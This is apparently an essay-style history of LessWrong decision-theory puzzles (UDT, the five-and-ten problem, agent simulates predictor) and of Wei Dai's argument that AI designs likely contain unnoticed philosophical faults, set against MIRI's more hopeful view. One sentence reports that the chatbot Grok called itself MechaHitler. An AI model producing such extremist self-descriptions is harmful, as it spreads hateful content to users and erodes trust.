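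The mistake is informative because Dai did not know he was making it. In worked examples, he had often described UDT as finding the best mapping and then following it, but his actual algorithm looked only for the best output for the input it had received. He had assumed that if each copy did this and took account of its links with the others, the best overall strategy would follow. At least one other member who had read the original posts also thought that UDT chose the best policy in advance. A programmer who implemented the algorithm as written would have built in the wrong answer to a question that Dai did not realize was open.

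McAllister questioned whether the original algorithm had failed. One can give the original UDT a mathematical intuition on which copy 1's choosing A makes copy 2 choose B, and it then wins the prize. Nesov called this cheating because it puts the answer in by hand, whereas a mathematical intuition is supposed to be a general procedure that works out such links from the code. McAllister then showed that a few plausible conditions, none of which mention what the agent ought to do, would rule out every mathematical intuition that loses this game, but he was not optimistic that similar conditions would be enough in other games.

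The repair also has a narrow range. It is straightforward when all the agents have the same code and preferences, because they can then compute the same best policy. Under UDT, the decision is in effect made by a single planner before anything has happened, and agents with different goals have no planner in common. Dai considered games between different agents the real target but did not see how to extend the approach to them.

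### The five-and-ten problem

Vladimir Slepnev tried to replace the mathematical intuition with something a programmer could write. In his *What a reduction of "could" could look like* (2010), the world and the agent are deterministic programs, and the agent can read the code of both. The agent searches for proofs, up to a maximum length, of statements of the form "if the agent returns A, then the world returns utility U", and then returns the action with the highest utility it has proved. In Newcomb's problem it can easily prove that taking one box implies $1,000,000 and that taking both implies $1,000, so it takes one box.

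The agent will return only one action, so the statements it proves about the others have false premises. In standard logic, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false, whatever Q is. For example, "if 2 + 2 = 5, then the moon is made of cheese" is true. We might therefore expect an agent that relies on such statements to prove absurd things about the actions it doesn't take.

Slepnev explained why this agent doesn't. Suppose it is going to take one box, but it can prove two different payoffs for taking both. It can then prove that taking both leads to a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction, so it can also prove that taking both pays a billion dollars, and it will take both, which conflicts with the supposition. So if the proof system is consistent, the agent can prove only one payoff for each action. In Newcomb's problem it can prove the correct payoffs, so it can't prove any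 others. One commenter worked out that the agent itself cannot complete this argument, because it cannot prove that its own proof system is consistent.

Another commenter pointed out a danger for agents that use probabilities instead of proofs. Suppose action 1 yields 1,000 and action 2 yields 5, but the agent's mathematical intuition assigns 99% probability to action 1 yielding 1 and action 2 yielding 5. The agent takes action 2 and receives 5. Its belief about action 2 was correct, and its belief about action 1 also counts as true in logic, because an if-then statement is true when its condition is false and the agent never took action 1. Scoring the intuition on whether its statements turn out to be true would therefore not have caught the mistake.

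Proof-based agents turned out to be vulnerable too. In the simplest example, an agent can take either $5 or $10. *A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals*, a later post, gives the agent as a short program. It searches for a proof of what each choice would pay. If it finds a proof on which the $5 pays more, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Now let X be the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0". The trouble arises as follows:

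1. Suppose that X has a proof. Given enough time, the agent will find it and take the $5.
2. In that case X is true. The agent takes the $5 and gets $5, and the part about the $10 is true because the agent doesn't take the $10.
3. The agent's proof system is strong enough to carry out steps 1 and 2. It therefore proves the statement "if X is provable, then X is true".
4. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, states that a system which proves "if X is provable, then X is true" also proves X.
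5. So X does have a proof, and the agent takes the $5.

The proof is valid, so checking it more carefully would not help. The statement about the $10 is true because the agent relies on the proof.

Slepnev gave a rigorous version in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), and credited Benja Fallenstein with first seeing that such proofs were a problem for UDT. In his version, a separate program searches for the spurious proof and gives it to the agent. Slepnev was more concerned that a programmer could do the same thing by accident than on purpose. A genuine proof that the $10 is better has to trace what the world does when the agent takes it. If that involves a long calculation, the genuine proof is long too, while the spurious proof can skip the calculation and stay short. An agent that starts with the actions likely to have short proofs, which seems a harmless way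 to save time, may then find the spurious one first. If the long calculation ends in a payoff of $0, a spurious proof can lead the agent to the right choice, so a test on that case would not reveal the fault.

Slepnev's 2010 agent looks through all proofs up to a length limit before it acts, so it avoids the trap as long as the genuine proofs fall within that limit. He noted that several other designs on the forum were safe by construction. These designs made the proof search safe, but they did not settle what it means to say that a program would have got $10 if it had done something it provably does not do. Soares and Fallenstein later compared causal graphs and proof search as two approaches to this question in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*. The later post on spurious counterfactuals proposes a way of supposing a different action that handles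 the $5 and the $10 correctly. A commenter replied that it was basically CDT, and so might fail on the harder cases that proof-based UDT was meant for, such as the absent-minded driver.

### Agent simulates predictor

In the same discussion of August 2009, Dai had described a case in which more computing power leaves an agent worse off. Two similar agents play the prisoner's dilemma in turn, and the second sees the first one's move. A UDT agent doesn't update on the move it sees, so it can still treat the two decisions as linked and cooperate. But suppose the second agent has enough computing power to calculate the first agent's move by simulating it. The move is then a known mathematical fact, which stays the same whatever choice the second agent considers, so the second agent defects. The first agent can foresee this in general terms, so it defects too.

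Dai's theory, UDT, gave the second agent no way to avoid this result. An agent using UDT chooses the best output according to its mathematical intuition, but it doesn't choose how that intuition works. The agent might have done better with a less thorough intuition. Dai said he didn't know what to do about this, except to add it to the pile of unsolved problems.

Drescher turned the difficulty into a version of Newcomb's problem that forum members call "agent simulates predictor". According to Timelines Wiki, he proposed it on a private mailing list in April 2010, and Slepnev published it in May 2011. The predictor has less computing power than the agent and can't run the agent's program, so it relies on general reasoning about how such an agent decides. The agent runs the predictor's program, learns the prediction, treats it as fixed, and takes both boxes because that pays $1,000 more. The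 predictor reasons that this kind of agent will take both boxes, so it leaves the opaque box empty. The agent gets $1,000, but might have gotten $1,000,000 if it had been unable to simulate the predictor.

Slepnev also devised a formal model, described in *Agents that can predict their newcomb predictor*. It uses two standard systems of axioms. Peano arithmetic covers the whole numbers, and ZFC is a theory of sets strong enough to prove that the theorems of Peano arithmetic are true. The agent first looks for a proof that one of its actions yields $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, and finally $0. It takes the first action for which it finds such a proof.

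In one case, the predictor searches all the proofs in Peano arithmetic, and the agent searches proofs in ZFC up to a fixed length. ZFC proves that the predictor's methods are reliable, so the agent can prove that the prediction will match its action. It finds no proof that an action yields $1,001,000, but it proves that taking one box yields $1,000,000, so it takes one box and gets the $1,000,000.

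The result changes if the agent and the predictor trade places. The agent now searches all the proofs in Peano arithmetic, including one that traces the predictor's entire run and shows what it predicts. If the prediction is one box, the agent proves that taking both yields $1,001,000, and takes both. If the prediction is two boxes, it proves that taking both yields $1,000, finds no proof of anything better, and again takes both. The predictor can prove all this in ZFC within its own length limit, so it predicts two boxes and the agent gets $1,000.

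Some readers were not convinced that the agent had made a mistake. One argued that an agent can run an accurate description of itself without having made up its mind, so a good simulation of the predictor should leave the prediction open until the agent decides. A commenter on the formal model pointed out that the agent in the second case has no proof that the predictor's axioms are consistent, which might justify taking both boxes. The commenter still found it worrying that the agent proves that taking one box yields nothing but cannot prove that it yields a million. One might expect an agent that reasoned soundly about its options to prove both or neither.

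One proposed remedy was for the agent to decide early. If it quickly finds a proof that the predictor will match its choice, it can act on the proof before it has computed enough to simulate the predictor. This may work in a particular example, but it requires a rule for when to stop thinking, and other agents may be predicting that rule too. Dai proposed UDT2, a further version of his theory, on the mailing list in 2011. Neither proposal had been accepted as a solution by the end of 2012.

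### Tests that single out one theory

Forum members had criticized CDT because its followers end up poorer in Newcomb's problem. *Problematic Problems for TDT* (2012) made the same complaint about TDT. An obviously rigged test would prove nothing, because one can design such a test against any theory. For example, Omega could leave the opaque box empty for anyone who runs TDT. A commenter illustrated the point with "alphabetic decision theory", under which the agent picks whichever option comes first in alphabetical order. Its followers do very well if Omega pays them $1,000 and tortures everybody else.

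Yudkowsky had proposed a standard for excluding such tests in a 2010 paper. Under it, a fair problem rewards agents for what they do and what others predict they will do, regardless of how they reach their decisions. The post presented two problems that seem to meet this standard.

In the first, Omega announces that it has already simulated a TDT agent facing this problem. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the simulated agent took one box, and nothing if the simulated agent took both. The transparent box contains $1,000 as usual. A TDT agent knows that its choice will match the simulation's, so it takes one box and gets $1,000,000. A CDT agent, or any other agent not running TDT, can work out that the simulated agent took one box, and then take both boxes for $1,001,000. If the transparent box instead contained nearly $1,000,000, such an agent would win almost twice as much as the TDT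 agent.

In the second problem, an agent may take one of ten boxes, only one of which contains $1,000,000. Omega has simulated a TDT agent and put the money in the box that the simulated agent was least likely to choose, or the lowest-numbered such box if there was a tie. A TDT agent can do no better than pick at random, which makes all ten boxes tie. The money is therefore in box 1, and the agent has a 10% chance of finding it. Any other agent can work this out, take box 1 and win every time. With 1,000 boxes, the TDT agent's chance would be 0.1%.

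Several commenters replied that the agents don't face the same problem. A CDT agent knows that it isn't the simulated agent, but a TDT agent is by its nature unable to find this out. Others accepted this but said the fault then lay with Yudkowsky's definition, which counts the problem as fair.

A further variant removes part of the asymmetry by having Omega toss a coin to decide whether to simulate a CDT agent or a TDT agent. Omega fills the opaque box only if the simulated agent takes one box. The TDT agent takes one box and averages $500,000. The CDT agent takes both and averages $501,000, but the opaque box is full only when Omega has simulated the TDT agent. The TDT agent would do worse by copying the CDT agent, because the opaque box would then always be empty and each agent would get only $1,000.

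This suggests a way to separate these problems from Newcomb's. According to TDT, a CDT agent in Newcomb's problem could have got the million by choosing differently. A TDT agent facing the simulated TDT agent can't get $1,001,000, because if it took both boxes, so would the simulation. It does as well as it can, though another agent can do better. Causal theorists won't be persuaded, because they say the same of the two-boxer in Newcomb's problem. They have long complained that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality, and the post raises the question of whether TDT's supporters can make the same complaint about these problems without accepting it about Newcomb's.

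Some members looked for a way for TDT agents to win. Suppose two TDT programs, Alice and Bob, are identical except for a comment in the code giving the program's name. If Omega reveals that it simulated Alice, Bob can tell that he was not simulated and take both boxes. But a program that treats such a trivial difference as important may also refuse to cooperate with its near-twin in the prisoner's dilemma. One member thought that a sophisticated program could distinguish the two situations, because in the prisoner's dilemma Alice and Bob are each looking at the other, whereas the simulated Alice is looking at herself. Even then, Omega can simulate Bob instead, and Bob will lose out.

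Yudkowsky had accepted in 2010 that some problems should have no solution. He imagined an agent that must pick red or green after hearing that a simulation of itself with the same information picked the wrong color and was shot. Whichever color it leans toward, it can infer that the other would have been better. If no theory can win every fair test, a designer has to judge which tests an AI is likely to meet. The 2012 post raises the question of whether predictors are more likely to confront AIs with Newcomb's problem or with problems like those it describes, and pure decision theory cannot answer it.

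### The repairs as of 2012

Some of these problems are related. Drescher's digit of pi, the five-and-ten problem and agent simulates predictor all arise in reasoning about mathematical facts, which Dai had called unsolved in his first post. They showed how hard that known problem was. The numbered copies are a clearer case of a problem that nobody had suspected, and Dai solved it, at least for true copies, in the post that announced it.

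| Problem | Date | What exposed it | How far repaired by 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty | August 2009 | Dai's attempt to write UDT as an algorithm | Unsolved |
| Translating human preferences into preferences over programs | August 2009 | The same attempt | Unsolved |
| TDT agents would want to replace TDT | August 2009 | Nesov's comparison with theories that choose whole strategies | Avoided by switching to UDT |
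| TDT agent treats a digit of pi as depending on its choice | February 2010 | Drescher's transparent boxes | Yudkowsky sketched a rule but had no general account |
| Copies fail to choose differently | February 2010 | Dai's two numbered copies | Solved by UDT1.1 for agents with the same code and preferences |
| Agent simulates predictor | April 2010, published May 2011 | Drescher's predictor with less computing power than the agent | Proposals only |
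| Five-and-ten problem | Rigorous version March 2012 | Fallenstein's warning and Slepnev's use of Löb's theorem | Some proof-searching designs avoid it |
| Fair tests that TDT agents lose | May 2012 | A predictor that simulates a TDT agent | Members disagreed about whether TDT needed repair |

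## Wei Dai's argument that many more problems remain unseen

For six months after posting his decision algorithm, Dai wrongly believed that it chose the best overall policy. More people had been wrong for longer about more famous ideas. Dai came to doubt that the designers of a very capable AI could tell finished philosophy from philosophy with undiscovered faults.

He made his case in scattered posts and comments over some fifteen years. In its strongest form, the argument has five premises and a conclusion:

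1. Expected utility maximization, Bayesian updating and the universal prior each looked complete to capable people. (Historical claim)
2. Each turned out to be wrong or incomplete. (Historical claim that includes a philosophical judgment)
3. The faults surfaced only when people tried to specify an AI. (Historical claim)
4. An AI's design also answers many other philosophical questions, and nobody has examined most of those answers as closely. (Claim about AI design)
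5. Answers that nobody has examined closely are at least as likely to be faulty as ones that experts thought complete. (Inductive step)
6. An AI's design therefore probably contains hidden problems. (Conclusion)

The historical claims are the easiest to check, and some hold up better than others.

### Three ideas that looked complete

Bayesian updating specifies how an agent should revise its probabilities, but not which ones to start from. The universal prior, which grew out of Ray Solomonoff's work in the 1960s, supplies the starting probabilities. It treats every program as a hypothesis about what the agent will observe, and each extra bit in a program's length halves its weight. Worlds with simple laws therefore start out more probable than worlds with complicated ones, which is a precise version of Occam's razor.

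In *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* (2010), Dai wrote that both expected utility maximization with Bayesian updating and the universal prior were likely to be "wrong or incomplete". He added in the comments that almost all professional philosophers accepted updating and expected utility. Readers who knew philosophers disputed this. One guessed from his own conversations that 80% of them were unfamiliar with the two ideas. Another thought that the ideas dominated among specialists in probability and decision theory, but not in philosophy as a whole. These objections do little to weaken Dai's argument, because an AI's designers would probably consult the specialists.

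Whether the ideas are wrong is more contentious. In November 2009, according to the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*, Dai shared a paper by Paolo Ghirardato that gives a set of axioms for choice over time. An agent satisfies them exactly when it maximizes expected utility and updates by Bayes' rule. Dai pointed out that counterfactual mugging and the absent-minded driver violate one of the axioms. An agent that pays Omega must therefore give up that axiom, but someone who thinks the agent should refuse can keep it. When a commenter in 2010 flatly said that updating is wrong in counterfactual mugging, another asked whether this was really so uncontroversial that Dai could use it as a premise.

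The objection to the universal prior is that it covers only worlds that a program could generate. It gives zero probability to a world containing a halting oracle, a device that can tell whether any program will ever stop, because no program can do that. A person who repeatedly saw such a device answer correctly might come to believe it was a halting oracle, but an agent with this prior never could. Yudkowsky replied that the agent would still predict the device's answers as well as any person, since the person's way of reasoning is among the programs the prior covers.

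Dai answered with a betting game. Every round reveals a 1, except for rare rounds that fall on busy beaver numbers. The busy beaver number for a given size is the largest number that any program of that size can produce before it stops, and these numbers grow faster than any sequence a program can calculate. The size doubles from one exception to the next. A person who has guessed the pattern can describe the next exception in a few symbols and bet on it. The agent needs a much longer program for each new exception, so it gives the right program too little weight to bet on. One critic objected that the person starts out knowing the pattern. Dai replied that the usual defense of the universal prior is that, in the long run, it does as well as any rival program, even one with a head start. That defense assumes a computable world, and his example was meant for those who had extended it to other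 worlds. Yudkowsky conceded that an agent reasoning in logic might make better decisions in such a world, though not better predictions of what it would observe.

A natural repair is to weight hypotheses by the length of their shortest description in a logical language, instead of by the length of a program. Dai objected that a device able to decide the truth of every sentence in that language has no finite description in it, so the new prior would rule that device out too. Another member argued that if every system of description has such a limit, the limit gives no reason to reject any particular one.

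Dai's history counts against the claim that AI was needed to expose the faults. When a commenter in 2010 traced the updateless idea to human feelings about pride and honor, Dai answered that he had first thought of it while trying to understand anthropic reasoning. He made his argument about logical languages in a mailing-list post, "is induction unformalizable?", which the timeline dates to July 2005, nearly four years before LessWrong existed. The claim fits the replacement theories better, since the numbered copies and the five-and-ten problem came up when members wrote agents as programs. More accurately, faults tend to appear when someone writes an idea out in full or applies it to unfamiliar cases, such as minds that can be copied, and the builders of an AI would have to do both.

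### What Dai wrote between 2009 and 2012

Dai opened the 2010 post by writing that to create a Friendly AI, people must either solve most of the outstanding problems in philosophy or solve metaphilosophy, and do so within decades. By metaphilosophy he meant the study of what philosophy is, how people do it and how to program an AI to do it. He was not optimistic, but he thought metaphilosophy might be slightly easier, or at least that people had put less work into it.

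He then cited the history of decision theory as a success. People had started with no concept of probability, developed subjective probability, expected utility and the universal prior, and recently even recognized that these ideas were flawed. Dai found this surprising in a species whose ancestors foraged and farmed, because he saw no reason why natural selection would have prepared them for philosophy. So in 2010 he was using the discovery of these flaws as evidence that people are good at philosophy.

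One reader suggested that some mistakes might be "self-shadowing", meaning that they prevent whoever makes them from noticing them, so there could be faults that nobody could ever find. Dai saw a reasonable chance that people have no such blind spots, because a single general ability to philosophize might overcome them all. Another commenter thought it equally possible that people rely on many unrelated rules of thumb, which rarely all fail in the same place. Dai's answer is more hopeful than much of what he wrote later, but it still allows for many hidden problems, since people may not yet have found the faults they are able to find.

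Dai is not known to have stated the inference explicitly between 2009 and 2012. The opening of his 2010 post comes closest, but it mentions unsolved problems that philosophers already know about. On 6 June 2012, he posted a list of the problems behind updateless decision theory (UDT) and another titled "Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction", but both lists contain problems he could already name.

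### Three ways to build a Friendly AI

Dai was more specific about how much philosophy an AI would need in *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”* (2013). He had in mind an AI that would take over the universe and make the best possible use of it. To know what is valuable, it would need a full moral philosophy, which seemed to depend in turn on the philosophy of mind, metaphysics and aesthetics. It would also need answers in decision theory, epistemology and the philosophy of mathematics, or it could be stuck making bad decisions forever. He thought that this covered essentially all the major areas of philosophy, and he saw three ways to deal with it:

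- Normative AI: the builders solve every problem in advance and write the solutions into the program. Philosophers have worked on some of these problems for centuries with little progress. The builders would also have to anticipate every philosophical problem that the AI might encounter until the end of the universe.
- Black-box metaphilosophical AI: the AI uses the minds of human philosophers to solve its problems, although its builders don't understand how philosophers do it. It is hard to test something one doesn't understand. Some designs would also have to become superhumanly powerful before they could get any answers, so nobody could test them safely beforehand, and they might cause a disaster in the meantime.
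- White-box metaphilosophical AI: the builders work out what doing philosophy consists of and write it as an algorithm. Dai thought this might be the most promising approach, because too few people had tried it to show that it was beyond human ability. But he saw no visible progress and no clear hints about how to proceed.

Hidden problems are most obviously a danger for normative AI. Dai could name some problems in advance, such as those of agents that can be copied, but he also asked "what might we be missing?" Elsewhere in the post he sounded more confident. Some critics of MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute, said that nobody could yet tell which problems the builders of a Friendly AI would have to solve. Dai thought people could largely foresee the kinds of problems, and that they all looked superhumanly difficult.

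These remarks are compatible, because someone can expect a kind of problem without knowing the specific problem. In early 2009 it was easy to foresee that an AI would need a decision theory, but forum members took three more years to reach a rigorous version of the five-and-ten problem. Still, in 2013 Dai was pessimistic mainly because the known problems looked hard, and only secondarily because there might be others.

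How much philosophy a design has to get right also depends on what its builders want from it. Dai distinguished a Friendly AI from an AI that merely avoids causing a disaster, and he thought the second project depended much more on what sort of AI people would build. One commenter said he would be happy with an AI that made people on Earth better off and left them the option of using the rest of the universe later.

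Another commenter suggested postponing most of the philosophy. The AI's goal would be to carry out the conclusions of a team of people emulated through detailed computer simulations of their brains, who could take as long as they needed. The builders would then have to solve only decision theory, powerful optimization and perhaps emulation. Dai found it fairly convincing that cruder AI modeled on the brain would arrive before accurate emulations. The builders would also still have to settle decision theory before switching the AI on, and the commenter conceded that an error there seemed like a "more elusive risk".

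### Errors that look like solutions

Later in 2013, Dai asked in *Outside View(s) and MIRI’s FAI Endgame* what could justify an AI team in thinking it had complete and correct solutions to a wide range of philosophical problems. Given how past attempts in philosophy had gone, it seemed obvious to him that the team very probably would not have them.

In a discussion with Yudkowsky, Wei Dai said he worried most that the institute's researchers would arrive at wrong answers and believe they were right. Setting aside the risk of speeding up AI development, he would have wanted the institute to try if the only danger had been failing to solve a problem and wasting its donors' money. A team that knows it has no answer can wait, ask for help or build something less ambitious, but a team that wrongly thinks it has succeeded will go ahead and see no reason to check again.

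One of Dai's examples was metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true. Yudkowsky had often said that he had solved it, but Dai was completely dissatisfied with the solution and had written several posts explaining why. He also thought Yudkowsky was overconfident about utilitarianism and personal identity. Dai had doubts about his own side's work too. He thought the idea behind both timeless decision theory (TDT) and UDT, that a decision settles a logical fact about what a program returns, was a step in the right direction. But it still led to paradoxes, and he wondered whether a fundamentally different approach would make more sense.

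In his known writing from 2009 to 2012, Dai came closest to inferring that many more problems remain unseen when he discussed the history of two theories. A forum member had argued in 2009 that the vague ideas involved in AI safety might turn out to have simple mathematical cores, as rational choice did in Bayesian decision theory and Occam's razor did in Solomonoff's theory of induction. *So You Want to Save the World*, a guide for would-be researchers, offers similar examples as grounds for optimism. Dai saw the same history as a reason for doubt, because both theories had looked very good but turned out to be incomplete or not quite right. He added that the people who first developed them had failed to notice the problems that others later found. If an AI team came up with new ideas of the same caliber, he did not see how it could become confident that they were final.

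This is a claim about how far to trust a good idea, not about how many problems remain. But if even good ideas are fairly likely to contain faults, a design that depends on many of them probably contains at least one fault. Suppose a design relies on 20 philosophical answers, each with an independent 90% chance of being right. The chance that all 20 are right is 0.9 to the 20th power, or about 12%. The argument therefore works even if most philosophical ideas are right, provided the design depends on many separate answers. It doesn't establish how much harm a wrong answer would do.

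Dai later compiled a list of such questions in *Problems in AI Alignment that philosophers could potentially contribute to* (2019). Under decision theory alone, it includes the standard debates, how to reason about what a program would have done, and how agents should behave when they can read each other's code. The list supports the premise that an AI's design raises many philosophical questions. But it covers only problems that had come up in Dai's own thinking, so it isn't direct evidence of how many he and everyone else had overlooked.

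### How Dai later described his path

In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), Dai described moving from probability theory to decision theory and then to metaphilosophy. It seemed to him that anyone interested in a hard enough problem would end up in metaphilosophy by asking what the subject rests on, yet almost nobody had joined him. In the comments, he said he had gone on to more basic questions partly because he was dissatisfied with his own solutions and kept finding more open problems he didn't know how to solve.

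The timeline supports the outline of this story. Dai wrote a message about probability and copying in 1997, wrote about probability and decision theory together in March 1998, and published his first LessWrong post on metaphilosophy in July 2010, almost a year after UDT. But the dates can't confirm his motives. His remark about finding more and more open problems fits the inference well, but he made it more than a decade after the events, and in 2010 he had drawn a more cheerful lesson from some of the same discoveries.

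He also suspected that academic philosophers were not looking very hard for faults, since most authors he had read on anthropic reasoning and decision theory didn't seem to try hard to poke holes in their own ideas. A commenter who had been a graduate student in philosophy thought this was probably part of the explanation. He recalled a professor's cynical theory that an author who finds an interesting flaw in his own argument should leave it out of the paper, because reviewers will notice the flaw, see a chance to publish an easy reply, and be more inclined to recommend the paper. If many philosophers do this, their published theories will look sounder than they know them to be.

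Another commenter argued that people make the most progress on difficult questions when they get constant feedback from the world, and he doubted that thinking harder was the answer. He said that building a company, raising money and debating people had made him far less confused than reading had. Dai asked which philosophical questions he expected to clear up in this way, and who had done it before. If the commenter is right, people may discover many of the hidden problems once they use AI systems in practice. That would help less with the kind of AI Dai had described in 2013, whose builders might have no chance for trial and error.

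### Illegible problems

By 2025, Dai was concerned with the people who decide whether to release an AI as well as those who design it. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), he called a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it. They are then unlikely to release an AI, or allow its release, while the problem appears unsolved. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so they may well release the AI, or allow its release, without a solution.

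Dai concluded that solving a very legible problem might do little good or even cause harm, because it removes a reason to delay the release of powerful AI and so leaves less time for the illegible problems. Making an illegible problem legible does not have this drawback, and he considered it almost as good as solving the problem.

One reader questioned whether leaders hold back because of problems they can see. He pointed out that the Pentagon had announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot Grok caused a scandal by calling itself MechaHitler. He also asked for concrete examples of illegible problems, and suspected that researchers had neglected many of them for good reason. Dai discussed an earlier counterargument from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, which he restated as the idea that researchers may have to solve some legible problems first to gain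 the knowledge and skills that less legible ones require.

Dai responded to the requests for examples with *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025), a list of problems he had worked on over the years. It covers probability theory, decision theory, metaethics and metaphilosophy, and includes problems with Solomonoff's theory and with UDT, his own proposal. He thought some of the problems had become more legible, while others were still largely illegible to many important groups. None was fully hidden, since he and others had already written about them.

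At the end of the post, Dai went further and argued that there are probably important safety problems that decision-makers and even their advisors can't recognize. It is therefore very risky, he wrote, to base major decisions about AI only on the problems they can recognize. This is close to the conclusion of the original argument, although a problem that advisors miss may still be familiar to someone on a forum. Dai credited the point to a discussion with another member, Will Petillo, and thought that persuading leaders of it might achieve more than explaining the problems to them one at a time.

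### Who else drew the lesson

Few of the people who worked on the puzzles seem to have adopted the whole argument. In 2010, Dai described a consensus on LessWrong and at the Singularity Institute that UDT was at least on the right track. Most members who accepted that the old theories had failed seem to have taken the failure as a reason to improve on them. One defender of MIRI's research later drew a lesson like Dai's, inferring deeper ignorance from the known puzzles, but only about decisions. He thought the strange behavior that follows from causal and evidential decision theory (CDT and EDT) pointed to big holes in our understanding of how decision-making works.

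The AI researcher Rohin Shah accepted part of Dai's case. In the comments on *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), he agreed that people should put more effort into philosophy because they might otherwise lose a great deal of value, but he did not agree that a pretty good future required enormous progress. One reader of the 2025 list endorsed the broader worry. He thought people at AI companies cared about the long-run future but had little idea how easily they could miss the best outcomes, because nobody knows which considerations will prove crucial.

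In a later comment, Dai recalled hoping that a significant fraction of all philosophers would take up AI safety once very capable AI was visibly close, with enough time and money to work through problems like those on his 2019 list. He judged that almost exactly the opposite had happened.

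## The Singularity Institute's view that researchers can solve the problems first

Yudkowsky knew about most of these faults and had found some of them himself, but he was more hopeful. He thought hard philosophical problems were ultimately simple, and he expected a small group of researchers to make progress on the ones that mattered for a Friendly AI. On this view, a puzzle such as counterfactual mugging shows where people are confused about decisions, and research can clear up the confusion.

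### Short answers to hard questions

Dai challenged this view in August 2013, in *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame*, using one of Yudkowsky's own standards. Taking the outside view of a project means predicting its outcome from the record of similar projects, without relying on its details. Yudkowsky had written that the outside view works better for problems with similar causes, where people tend to be too optimistic and often meet unforeseen trouble. Dai asked whether anyone thought the philosophical problems in AI design were an exception. He wrote that philosophers had taken many steps in the right direction but had fully solved virtually none of their significant problems.

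Yudkowsky replied that these problems are not hard in the way that predicting a protein's structure is hard. He expected the true answers to fit on a page or less once all the confusion was gone. In a private message to Dai, he had implied that he had already found a few of them. One answered the question of whether a tree makes a sound if it falls in a forest where nobody can hear it. The tree makes vibrations in the air but causes no experience of hearing, and people have nothing left to argue about once they separate these two meanings of "sound". The others concerned free will and the nature of truth.

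Dai accepted the answer about the tree, which seemed to be the standard one among philosophers, but he had strong reservations about the other two. He also denied that the length of an answer is a good guide to how hard the problem is. Whether P = NP is a hard problem, even though the answer is just yes or no. Dai doubted that an answer would fit on a page if it had to include the reasons for believing it. Mathematicians can settle a question with a proof, but Dai didn't think anyone knew a comparable way to justify a philosophical answer. In his view, the best people can do is gain confidence very slowly, by trying and failing to find flaws in an idea or to come up with a better one.

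UDT1.1, the version of Dai's theory that chooses a whole policy, has a rule that fits on one line, as Yudkowsky would have predicted. But Dai's earlier rule was just as short, and he took six months to notice what was wrong with it. Both rules also contain a symbol for the mathematical intuition, a component nobody knew how to write. Yudkowsky could fairly reply that a theory with such a gap is still confused, and so isn't yet the page-long answer he had in mind. But then a researcher with a short, elegant theory can't tell from its length whether it is finished.

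### Whose failures count as evidence

Yudkowsky also denied that he could infer much about his own chances from the philosophers' record. He said they had taken completely different approaches, and those who couldn't agree about free will seemed to him like "entirely different sorts of creatures". He made an exception for Gary Drescher, who had solved free will in the same way he had. Yudkowsky said that even this one case would make him nervous if Drescher had then spent decades applying Yudkowsky's planned methods to the search for a nonperson predicate, a test for recognizing computations that are definitely not people.

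Dai asked who else would count. Other people had reached exactly the same answer about the tree, and Dai had independently come up with some of the same ideas about decisions. He also asked whether Yudkowsky would become less confident if Drescher disagreed with several of his ideas. Timeless and updateless decision theory (TDT and UDT) are both based on the idea that a decision settles a logical fact about a program's output. When Dai last discussed this idea with Drescher, Drescher was not convinced and was still looking for alternatives.

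Yudkowsky is right that one method's failures are weak evidence about a very different method. But if hardly anyone has used his method, he also has little evidence that it works. The closest thing to a track record is forum members' work with programs and proofs between 2009 and 2012. They solved the problem of the numbered copies almost at once, but after more than a year they had only proposed solutions to the one about the agent that simulates its predictor.

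Another participant thought Dai was judging philosophy unfairly, because people usually stop calling a problem philosophy once they solve it and hand it over to a science, so the problems that remain are bound to look intractable. Someone answered with a passage from the philosopher David Chalmers. In a 2009 survey of about 1,000 professional philosophers, opinion on the major questions typically split between 50–50 and 70–30. Chalmers accepted that today's big questions are bound to be unsettled. A fair test would have asked philosophers in 1611, 1711 and so on to name the big questions, then checked how far their successors came to agree on them. He predicted that this test would show much less convergence in philosophy than in other fields.

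Dai added that the problems that left philosophy generally had solutions people could check by proof or experiment. He didn't think the problems in designing a Friendly AI were like that. The other participant replied that nobody can tell in advance which problems will turn out to be easy.

Decision theory falls on both sides of Dai's line. Anyone can check Slepnev's proof that a spurious argument can mislead an agent, or work out that two copies with the same tie-breaking rule will both choose A. But no proof or experiment has settled whether an agent should pay Omega after the coin has landed heads. People who agree on every payoff and probability in that case can still disagree about what the agent should do.

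### Reasons to expect progress

In a 2013 forum thread, *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*, people asked why MIRI, as the Singularity Institute was called by then, thought it had a reasonable chance. Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine an ordinary mathematical problem of no great importance, on which they would expect workshops and paid researchers to make progress. He thought that people who expected no progress on Friendly AI were mistakenly inferring the problem's difficulty from its importance. He also wrote that it is hard to contribute much to a problem when many people are already working on it, but hardly anyone was working on this one.

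A potential donor answered that he accepted MIRI was making progress but doubted it would succeed. He said its researchers would get only one attempt, and they were racing against people with the easier task of building a powerful AI without making it friendly. Being 80% of the way there would be no use if everyone died first. Yudkowsky said he didn't know how to estimate the probability of success, because people sometimes do things that had looked impossible. He asked what odds the donor would have given beforehand that Yudkowsky would write the world's most popular Harry Potter fan fiction and use it to recruit International Mathematical Olympiad medalists.

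That is a reasonable argument for trying, but a weaker reply to Dai, who feared that the researchers would reach wrong answers and believe them. Unlike a badly received story, which fails in public, a mistaken theory of decisions may continue to look like a success to the people who hold it.

### From puzzles to a research agenda

The Singularity Institute had started turning the puzzles into a list of tasks before these exchanges. In 2011, the institute's Luke Muehlhauser wrote a guide for potential researchers. He grouped dozens of open problems under safe AI design, safe AI goals, and strategy. He warned that no one had yet stated most of them precisely, and that doing so was part of the work.

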